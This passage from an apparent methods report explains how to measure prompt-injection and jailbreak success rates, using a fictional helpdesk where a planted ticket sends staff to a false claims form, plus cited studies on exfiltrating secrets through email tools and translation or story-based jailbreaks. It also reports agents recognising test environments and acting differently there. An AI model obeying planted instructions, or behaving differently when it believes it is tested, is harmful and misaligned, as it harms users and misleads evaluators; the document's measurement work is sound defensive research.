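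The formula is nearly right for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but badly wrong for a hundred, presumably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. A company can't use the success rate for one attempt to calculate the risk from hundreds, or the rate for 15 attempts to calculate the risk from 200.

Within 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them. These rates match 8 and 11 successes in 14 scenarios. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the 95% intervals would be about 29–82% and 49–95%, too wide to show how much the safeguards helped. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded within 200 attempts, so the setting mattered more than the number of attempts.

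The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 don't form a trend, because they come from different benchmarks. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced the older one after Claude models scored almost perfectly. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is fairer, since both were tested on the newer benchmark. But an average attack success rate of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could mean that attacks succeed more than half the time in one scenario and never in the other 27.

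On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these figures and helped to develop the benchmark, so an independent replication would be valuable. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave developers the successful attacks on their own models to help them improve. If a developer trains on those attacks and the benchmark contains similar ones, the results will overstate its model's resistance to new kinds of attack.

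The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of all relevant scenarios, the result is compatible with a vulnerable share of up to about 2.8% in the full set. The test also doesn't measure what a swarm like Google DeepMind's would find with 320 queries per scenario.

### Repeated attempts when the text has to be retrieved

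Apart from levels 3 and 4 of *LLMail-Inject*, these tests place the attacker's text where the model is sure to read it. They therefore show how compliance changes with the number of attempts. In the helpdesk example, a more persuasive instruction would still succeed on at most the 30% of questions that retrieve the ticket.

Adapting injected text to the model can make the search less likely to return it. In the shopping-assistant experiments, adding instructions to a product description pushed it down the search results. A program that rewrites the text based only on whether the model obeyed would not correct for this. *LLMail-Inject* is closer to a real attack in this respect, because its contestants learned whether the search had returned their email and had to keep it relevant while they worked on the instruction.

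The contestants also received an answer after every submission. An attacker who plants a ticket in a company's helpdesk has to wait until an employee asks a suitable question, and may never learn which step failed. If the company uses a commercial product, the attacker can buy the same one, fill it with made-up documents and practise there. The attacker can then try hundreds of times to make the model follow injected instructions without the company seeing, but learns only roughly how the planted ticket will rank among the company's own documents.

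## How many trials are needed, and who decides what counts as success

A red team with its own copy of a product can run hundreds of trials too. The conclusions it can draw depend on how many different situations the trials cover and whether the judge marks each one correctly.

### Intervals for a success rate

A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the observed one. If a team repeated a whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the usual formula is

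$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in $\hat p$. The formula assumes that chance errors follow a bell-shaped normal curve, which is reasonable when a test has many successes and many failures. The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0%. If no trial succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the team hasn't proved the attack impossible.

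The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate rate $p$ would produce. It includes every $p$ for which

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true success rate were 2%, for example, the standard error over 100 trials would be 1.4 percentage points. An observed rate of 0% is within 1.96 standard errors of 2%, so the 95% confidence interval includes 2%.

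The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, was used earlier for single successes. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. This calculation doesn't use the normal curve. The table gives all three intervals for 100 trials.

| Successes in 100 trials | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
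|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and so needs many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for it. In their simulations, where the true rate was known, the normal 95% interval contained that rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. A red team making a security claim may reasonably prefer the exact interval, because an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than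 one that is too narrow.

### Ruling out a success rate

A team that sees no successes can use a one-sided limit, because it usually wants to know only how high the true success rate could still be. If the true rate is $p$, the probability that all $n$ independent trials fail is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 trials, that probability falls to 5% when $p$ is 2.95%. Seeing no successes in 100 trials therefore rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time.

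The number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a rate of $p$ is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If no injection succeeds, a team needs 59 trials to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, 299 trials to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single success raises the total needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473.

These are minimum numbers, and a product that meets the target can still fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of no successful injections in 299 trials is only 22%. Even at 0.1%, it is 74%. A team that expects a true rate close to its target should plan for more trials and allow for a few successful injections.

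The calculation also requires independent trials, so 299 runs of one question at temperature 0 won't do.

### More questions or more repeats

In the helpdesk example, 24 of the 400 runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{400}}\approx 1.2\text{ percentage points}$$

But all 24 successes come from four of the 40 questions, and ten runs of one question resemble each other far more than runs of ten different questions do. The team should first calculate a success rate for each question, which gives four rates of 60% and 36 of zero, and then treat these 40 rates as the data:

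$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{40}\times\frac{4(0.60-0.06)^2+36(0-0.06)^2}{39}}\approx 2.9\text{ percentage points}$$

Accounting for the grouping of runs by question widens the 95% interval around the observed 6% success rate from 3.7–8.3% to about 0.4–11.6%. Even the wider interval depends on the normal approximation, which is doubtful when only four of the 40 questions have any successes. As a rough check, a Wilson interval puts the share of vulnerable questions at 4–23%. If the attack works in 60% of runs on such questions, the end-to-end rate is between about 2.4% and 14%, so the true rate could be more than twice the observed rate.

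Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Repeated answers to one question aren't separate draws from that population, so pooling all the answers gives the wrong standard error. Groups of related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping.

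With $Q$ questions and $m$ runs of each, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in true success rate between questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs per question reduce only the second term. For the helpdesk data, $\sigma_b^2$ is about 0.031 and $\sigma_w^2$ about 0.027, which gives the following standard errors if new questions are similar to the original 40.

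| Questions | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 2.8 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.2 points |

Running the original questions ten times as often reduces the error in the estimate by a tenth of a point, while spreading the same 400 runs over 400 questions more than halves the error. A team that wants to estimate the average success rate should therefore add questions and repeat each one just often enough to see how much the results vary.

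Repeating runs is more worthwhile when new questions take a lot of work to prepare. If preparing a question takes as much work as $c$ runs, the best number of runs per question is about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$. With $c=20$ and the helpdesk variances, that is about four.

Repeated trials are also needed for any claim about a particular question, or about success within many attempts. Eight of the helpdesk questions retrieved the ticket but never produced the attacker's form. Ten failures in a row on one of them rule out only success rates above 26%, so the team can't call any of the eight safe, and testing other questions wouldn't change that.

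Lowering the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeating trials, because it pushes each question's success rate towards 0% or 100%. Miller gives an example of true/false questions where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 triples the variance between these questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating trials can't reduce that variance.

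A team testing a fix should reuse the same questions. If the fix halves the success rate on each of the four vulnerable questions, the average falls from 6% to 3%. The standard error of that change is 3.2 points if the team treats the two tests as unrelated, but 1.4 points if it calculates the change question by question, because the large differences between questions cancel out. The evidence that the fix works still comes from only four questions, so the normal approximation is again doubtful.

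### How different the questions are

A new question adds little if it only rewords an old one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with maths problems generated from templates. Across different selections of problems, the score on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten problems from each of ten templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

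The standard way to express this loss is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the squared standard error:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group. In the helpdesk data $\rho$ is about 0.53, so with ten runs per question the design effect is 5.8. The 400 runs therefore estimate the average rate about as precisely as 69 independent runs would.

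Qiu also tested whether a small pilot can predict the loss before the main test. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot, and individual pilots were off by up to 16%. The prediction had to account for how few templates there were to draw from, since the simple formula gave only 2.77.

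The correlation varies widely between kinds of test. For programming tasks taken from the same software project, it was only about 0.03. A red team can estimate it for helpdesk questions by running a pilot with a few rewordings of each of 15 or 20 questions, since these rewordings may not behave like variants of a maths template.

With very few groups, even the corrected methods give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered standard errors Miller recommends had this problem in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. In Qiu's most extreme case, all 40 programming tasks came from one project. A method that resamples whole projects then produced intervals that never contained the true score, because one project provides no information about how projects differ.

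### What the trials should represent

A red team that tests one document collection has the same problem. One collection is enough for a company that wants to know about its own helpdesk, though the team should test it at several dates because the contents change. A vendor that sells the assistant to hundreds of companies would learn more from asking ten questions about each of 40 collections than from asking 400 questions about one.

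The mix of questions matters as much as their number, because the 6% rate weights all 40 questions equally and employees may ask some more often than others. A team with access to the helpdesk's logs can sample questions from them at random. It can also choose some questions deliberately, such as those about confidential projects, but it should report those results separately or weight them by how often employees ask each question.

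An assistant's behaviour can also depend on what the user said earlier. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests in which a user mentions private information, such as a passport number, in an invented conversation with an assistant that can read and send email. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker, and fails if it only summarises the email.

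Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, fixed the type of private information, the format of the retrieved text and the tool the attacker wanted to misuse. They then created 2,000 prompts, each with its own conversation and its own passport number or other secret, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. Automated attacks refined an injection on random batches of training conversations, and the researchers measured its success rate on 500 test conversations.

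The success rate across the 2,000 prompts estimates how often one fixed email would work on users whose conversations the attacker has never seen. It doesn't cover differently worded requests, because the user's request is the same in every prompt. The researchers also assume that the assistant retrieves the attacker's email, so the rate measures only how often the assistant follows the email's instructions after retrieving it. A helpdesk version of the test would keep the planted ticket fixed, vary the employee's question and earlier messages, and run the search each time.

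### Why attacks need unseen scenarios

If a red team rewrites its ticket until it works on 15 of 20 questions, the 75% success rate isn't a fair estimate of how often the attack works in general. The team kept that wording because it did well on those questions, and some of its success may be luck or a close fit to their phrasing. To get a fair estimate, the team needs to test the ticket on questions it didn't use while writing it.

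Choosing the best of several finished attacks causes a similar error. If 20 injections each have a true success rate of 50% and their results are independent, the best will score about 65% on 40 test questions by chance, and about 54% on 500. Shi and colleagues chose the best of fewer than 20 injections by their scores on the test set itself. They justify this as modelling an attacker who submits only the best injection, but a real attacker can't know which one will do best on unseen conversations. With 500 examples, the exaggeration is probably small. A team with only 40 questions should choose the injection on one set and measure its success rate on another.

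The two sets also must not contain versions of the same question. In an early version of the analysis, Qiu used different templates in the pilot and the main test but found that most of the pilot's original questions reappeared in the main test as easier or harder versions. The overlap barely changed Qiu's main predictions, but it could matter more for an attack fitted to particular questions. If the red team develops its ticket on "How do I claim back the monitor I bought?", it should keep every rewording of that question out of the test set.

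Defences need to be tested on unseen scenarios for the same reason. When Shi and colleagues trained Gemini to resist injections, they included attacks that misused an email tool and left out those that misused a calendar tool. Their calendar tests could then show whether the training carried over to a tool that the training attacks hadn't included.

A team doesn't need to test on unseen scenarios if it is modelling an attacker with one known target. An attacker who knows that the finance director asks for the same report every Monday can tailor the attack to that request. The resulting success rate applies only to that request.

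### When judges disagree

If the judge marks trials wrongly, the measured success rate will be wrong however many trials are run. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion of success it stands in for, which they call an "oracle" and which evaluators can rarely access. How much the judge's verdicts differ from the oracle's depends on which judge is used.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges in October 2026, using eight jailbreaking methods on three open models. The simplest judge was a keyword check that counted a response as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to check whether a response refused the request and how specific and convincing it was.

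The disagreement was greatest for attacks that translate a harmful request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani. Nguyen and colleagues tried all four languages for each of 50 requests on each of three models, which made 150 cases. The keyword check counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the model-based judge 4 (2.7%). Of the eight attack methods, translation had the highest success rate under two of the judges and the lowest under the third.

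The responses themselves explain much of the gap. For Vicuna, one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The keyword check counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker nothing useful.

The model-based judge wasn't always the strictest, though. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a story, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the model-based judge found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they can't say how often each judge was wrong. Some of the disagreement also arose because the keyword check counted a success if any of several responses to a request passed, while the classifier evaluated only the response that a separate scoring program had picked.

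They also sent 50 requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2 with no attack. The keyword check found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the model-based judge for 50%. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the 5,000 answers were incoherent but happened to contain words from the request, and a weak judge can count such an answer as a success.

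These were jailbreaks, but the same problem arises with planted documents. If the assistant ignored the planted instruction and just answered the helpdesk question, a judge that checks for the absence of a refusal would count the answer as a success for the attacker.

### Judge errors under repetition

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. For a single attempt, this hardly matters. But if a scenario counts as successful when any of $k$ attempts does, and the errors are independent, the share of scenarios with at least one false success is

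$$1-(1-0.01)^k$$

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 10% after 10 attempts, 39.5% after 50 (the example Nguyen and colleagues give) and 63% after 100. A red team could report that an attack succeeded in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts when it had never worked. The share is lower if the judge tends to make the same mistake on the same scenarios, but a team can't count on that.

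To keep false successes below 5% of scenarios after 100 attempts, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.05%. Showing that the rate is this low would require the judge to classify around 5,800 failed attacks without a mistake, by the same calculation that gave 299 trials for a rate of 1%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 jailbreak responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the printed percentages for harmful and harmless responses appear to be swapped. In the paper's tests, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. This is partly because the first judge had already marked every response as harmful, so the set contained few of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily.

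The researchers suggest multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. This removes false successes but doesn't add back any that the judge missed. They can't estimate how many it missed because they labelled only the positive verdicts.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a fuller correction. A team has people label a small set of trials, then estimates the judge's true-positive rate (TPR, the share of real successes it recognises) and its false-positive rate (FPR). If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge should report

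$$\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, a true attack success rate of 1% appears as 2.9%. A team that wants to show that the true rate is below 1% should therefore test whether the judge's reported rate is below 2.9%. A reported rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of about 4.5%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the team measured the 2% FPR from two mistakes on 100 failed trials, its exact interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. At the upper end, false positives alone could account for the whole reported rate of 6%. The labelled trials also have to come from the attack and model being tested, because a judge's error rates can change with either.

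*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each case. With an FPR of 1% and 100 attempts, requiring three positives instead of one reduces the share of attacks that never work but are counted as successes from 63% to 8%. But it would also discard most real attacks that work 1% of the time, since they succeed at least three times in 100 attempts only 8% of the time. When positives are rare, having a person read all of them is better. A test that runs 40 questions 100 times each would produce about 40 false positives at an FPR of 1%, which one person can check in an afternoon.

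### Checking what the system did

When the attacker wants the system to take an action, a program can often check whether it did. Shi and colleagues count a success only if Gemini calls the email tool with an address that the attacker controls and the private information in the message. If the model only writes out the call as text, the attack has failed. A judge that read only the answer might count that as a success. It might also miss a real success, because an assistant can send the data and then give the user an ordinary summary.

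The evidence on language models as judges of agents is discouraging. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government AI institutes in which two models judged 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages. One judge disagreed with human labellers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people counted this as partial compliance. Model judges in attack tests can therefore miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes.

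The exercise also shows why evaluators need to define success before choosing a judge. In its injection tests, an agent failed if it carried out the planted instruction or refused the user's harmless request. That is a sensible measure of whether an agent behaves well, but subtracting the pass rate from 100% wouldn't give the attack's success rate, because some of the failures are refusals in which the attacker got nothing.

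Checks on the assistant's actions can also miscount successes. A program that searches outgoing messages for a passport number will miss one that the assistant has encoded or split in two. A program that counts every email to an outside address will include emails the user asked for, so the team needs runs without the planted document for comparison. If a filter outside the model blocks the message, the attempt counts as a success in a test of the model but a failure in a test of the whole product.

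Some attacks, including the helpdesk one, involve no action to check. The team can instead search each answer for the address of the attacker's form, which works well unless the assistant mentions the address to warn the employee about it. A person can then read every answer that contains the address, along with a random sample of those that don't, in case the assistant sometimes directs employees to the form without giving the address.

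## What a red-team report should state

The helpdesk team could give the result of its 400 runs as 6%, 10% or 20%, depending on what it counts, so its report has to state which figure it gives and how the team produced it.

A report should start with the attacker's access and knowledge. A supplier who can open tickets and a contractor who can edit the shared wiki have different chances of success, and the company would restrict their access in different ways. A November 2026 draft of NIST's attack taxonomy offers standard terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The report should also state whether the attacker knew the embedding model and the exact questions, since both make it much easier to get the injected text retrieved.

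Readers need to know how many questions the team used to judge how much evidence it has, and where the questions came from to judge what the results apply to. Questions drawn at random from the helpdesk's logs represent what employees ask, but questions written by the ticket's author may not.

A retrieval rate applies to one collection on one date. The team should report which copy of the collection it tested, the index version, the retrieval depth, and any re-ranking or trimming. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether a lower rate came from a fix or from new documents added to the collection.

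The same applies to the model's version, system prompt and sampling settings. The company that runs the model matters too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, they may allow different context lengths or store the model's numbers less precisely.

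The report should state the judge's criterion for a successful injection, the method of applying it, and how often people who checked the judge's verdicts disagreed with them.

The team should report the number of runs in the final test separately from the number it made while developing the attack, including failed runs. Leaving out the development runs would hide how much work the attack took. A ticket that took 5,000 runs on a private copy of the product requires a much more determined attacker than one that worked after five drafts, which almost anyone could build.

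A report should state retrieval and compliance rates separately, because they show where to look for a fix. A 6% end-to-end rate could mean that the search always returns the ticket and the model follows it 6% of the time, or that the search returns it 6% of the time and the model always follows it. Engineers would probably start with the search in the first case and the model in the second. Each rate should include its counts and an interval. If the report gives a rate of success within $k$ attempts, it should state $k$ and whether the team measured the figure or projected it from fewer runs.

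### Results by goal and severity

An average success rate across several attack goals can hide the result for the goal that matters most. Of the five malicious tasks behind CAISI's 57% average, running a script often succeeded, and it was serious because it lets an attacker launch further attacks. Stealing files seldom succeeded, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because of the harm it would do.

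A rare attack can have the same expected cost as a frequent one if each success does much more damage. Suppose that sending an employee to the false claims form costs the company £500 on average, and that a leak of the payroll file would cost £500,000. With a 6% success rate, the claims-form attack has an expected cost of £30 per question. An attack on the payroll file would have the same expected cost with a success rate of 0.006%. Showing that the rate is below 0.006% would take about 50,000 independent trials without a success.

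No ordinary red team can run that many trials, so testing can't show that the payroll risk is acceptable. The company would do better to remove the assistant's access to the payroll file or its ability to email files to outsiders. An engineer can check either change by inspecting the assistant's permissions. Repeated trials are more useful when a successful attack would do moderate harm, because a success rate of a few per cent can then decide whether a fix is urgent.

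### A specimen report

The table presents the 40-question test as a half-page report. Like the rest of the helpdesk example, its details are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outside supplier who can open one ticket, knows that staff claim for home equipment, and can't see the collection or the model's settings |
| Questions | 40, drawn at random from the expenses questions in September's logs |
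| Collection and search | Copy of the live collection from 1 October, index version 14, embedding search, depth 6, no re-ranking |
| Model | Assistant release 3.2, live system prompt, temperature 0.7 |
| Judge | Success means that the answer directs the employee to the attacker's form; one person read all 120 answers from runs that retrieved the ticket |
| Development | 22 drafts and 310 runs (287 failures) on 15 other questions |
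| Final test | 10 runs per question, 400 in total, with the wording of the ticket fixed in advance |
| Retrieval rate | 12 of 40 questions, 30% (95% interval 18–45%) |
| Compliance rate | 24 of 120 runs, 20% (8–37%) |
| End-to-end success rate | 24 of 400 runs, 6% (2–14%) |
| Success within k attempts | 6% for k = 1; 10% for k = 5 and k = 10 (4–23%) |
| Where it succeeded | Four questions, with 6 successes in 10 runs on each |
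| Severity | Moderate: the attacker collects employees' bank details |
| Severe goal, tested with a separate ticket | Emailing the payroll file to an outsider: 0 successes in 400 runs on the same 40 questions; up to 9% of similar questions could still be vulnerable |

The intervals for the compliance and end-to-end rates come from the share of vulnerable questions, as before. They are slightly too narrow because they don't include the uncertainty in the 60% success rate on those questions.

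A single demonstration would have produced only this sentence: "On 5 October 2026, a support ticket from outside the company caused the staff helpdesk to send an employee to a false claims form." The next table compares the decisions that this sentence and the specimen report can support.

| Decision | The sentence alone | The specimen report |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fix the flaw | Enough to justify a fix | Shows how urgent the fix is: at 500 such questions a day, about 30 employees get the false form, with a plausible range of 12 to 69 |
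| Which vendor's product is safer | No help | Describes a test that the team can repeat on the other product |
| Whether a patch worked | Enough only if the patch closes the route completely and an engineer can confirm this | Identifies four questions on which to rerun the ticket |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk | No help | Gives a rate to weigh against the cost of the claims-form attack, but can't settle the payroll risk |

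The list of vulnerable questions lets a tester check a patch with far fewer runs. Suppose a patch has no effect. A tester who reruns the ticket once, on a question picked at random from the 40, will see it fail 94% of the time and may conclude that the patch worked. If the tester instead runs it three times on each of the four vulnerable questions, all 12 runs will fail less than 0.01% of the time. The observed 60% may exaggerate the true rate, since the team identified these questions by their successes, but even at 30% all 12 runs would fail only 1.4% of the time. These runs test only the existing ticket, so the team should also try to write a new one that gets past the patch.

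Comparing vendors takes more work, because a ticket developed on one product may fit that product's weaknesses. CAISI reports that in the 2026 public competition, attacks on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. If a ticket developed on product A fails on product B, B may be safer, or the team may not have tried hard enough to attack it. A fairer test would use the same number of development runs on each product, then the same questions and documents for both.

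### When two published rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. Suppose 65% of patients survive with a new treatment and 40% with the old one. The new treatment isn't necessarily better if doctors followed patients on it for two years and those on the old one for three.

A meaningful comparison of two attack success rates has to meet two conditions. "Conceptual coherence" means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and "measurement validity" means that each rate is a sound measurement of its own quantity. To check the first condition, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which goals the test covers, what the attacker can do, and how the evaluators combined repeated attempts.

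They give an example of a comparison that breaks the first condition, from a jailbreaking study of Llama 2 13B Chat. A method that varies the model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, and an older method that adds an optimised string to the request succeeded on 31%, with the same target model and judge. But the first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the older method on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is more effective.

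Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition achieves without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on Llama 2, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. But a red team that claims to have found a clever injection should show that it beats a plain one with the same number of attempts.

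Changing the number of attempts can reverse which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared the story-based attack DeepInception with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. On the Vicuna model, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it had five searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one response. Rewriting trailed by 50 points when it had one search and each attack had at most five responses. Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of searches along with the number of responses, so they can't separate the two effects. They recommend comparing attacks under the same response limit.

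Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both system A and system B, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each, but it reports success rates of 46% for A and 60% for B. This would happen if it counted 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on A, compared with 90% and 30% on B. A team that compares two helpdesks should therefore check the judge's errors separately for each.

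If a test uses planted documents, the report should also state whether the search had to find them. The specimen report gives a 20% compliance rate and a 6% end-to-end rate for the same helpdesk, so comparing one product's compliance rate with another's end-to-end rate wouldn't show which is safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that readers can rarely correct these problems afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in great detail. A red team should therefore keep the question, retrieved passages, answer and verdict for every run, so that someone else can recalculate the rates with a different judge or number of attempts.

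### Official guidance on repeated testing

Much of the official advice on repeated testing is about ordinary benchmarks, which have no attacker. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to run several trials of each test item, document how many, and state how they combined the results. It also recommends reporting uncertainty, checking automated judges against human judgments, and choosing statistics to suit the purpose, such as worst-case figures for risk assessment. But its guidance doesn't set a number of trials, and it excludes red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

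Some of its advice needs adapting for attacks. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. If the helpdesk team randomly chose 10 of its 40 questions for the final test, there would be a 30% chance that the test included none of the four vulnerable questions. A team with so few questions should keep most of them for the final test.

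The guide builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which CAISI opened for comment from January to March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results, but only for automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. A more recent draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations designing their own evaluations. Comments close on 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

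NIST's companion document on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the helpdesk, the average success rate is 6% either way, but its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for the 40 questions tested and 2.9 points for similar questions that employees might ask. A report that gives an interval without saying which of the two it covers could make the evidence look more than three times as precise as it is. NIST also recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Its examples test knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't deal with attackers who adapt.

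CAISI's technical blog on agent hijacking is closer to the helpdesk problem. CAISI advises evaluators to measure success over several attempts where an attacker can retry with little effort, to develop attacks for the particular model, and to look at each malicious task separately. It used 25 attempts but doesn't say how many are enough. The blog doesn't cover retrieval.

The joint exercise by government AI institutes shows how uneven practice still is. Its tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which included prompt injections, used a single run for each combination of model and language in their main results. Seah and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that similar tasks sometimes had inconsistent outcomes for no clear reason. The cybersecurity tests, which measured how well agents solve hacking puzzles rather than how well they resist attack, used ten attempts per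 task. On one set of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45 tasks, and the other did on 39.

Seah and colleagues suggest measuring success within $k$ attempts in future exercises. They found that uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be a reasonable starting point for estimating the average, but they can easily miss rare successes. An attack that works 2% of the time has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

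### Cost, live systems and low rates

Repeated trials cost money, but a red team doesn't always have to repeat every step. In the helpdesk test, 40 searches would have shown that only 12 questions retrieve the ticket, so the team could have called the language model 120 times instead of 400 and still recorded the same 24 successes. This doesn't work if the model rewrites the query or decides whether to search.

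Live systems limit testing in other ways. A planted ticket could send real employees to a false form, and staff might notice and delete it before the team finishes. If the system can take actions, more trials also mean more chances of an accident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes US guidance for cases where an agent gets past its operator's controls during training or evaluation. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, and confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work. (The article calls NIST's centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

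A team can avoid most of these problems by running its trials on a copy of the system, then making a few checks with a harmless goal on the live one. The copy has to be realistic, because a model may behave differently in a test. Seah and colleagues found that agents sometimes recognised a simulated environment, and that some carried out a harmful task while warning against doing the same in the real world. A model may obey injected instructions more often than it would in real use if it treats the test as a game, or less often if it identifies the test as a safety test. The report should therefore give the results from the copy and the live system separately.

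The most serious objection to reporting a success rate is that managers may take a low one as proof of safety, for example by reading "6%" to mean that the helpdesk is 94% safe. The report should therefore give the expected number of victims per day next to the rate, along with the kind of attacker the test covered. If the measured rate is zero, the report should also give the upper limit on the true rate. Leaving out the rate wouldn't prevent misunderstanding, since a manager who sees only a demonstration may assume that the attack always works or that it was a fluke.

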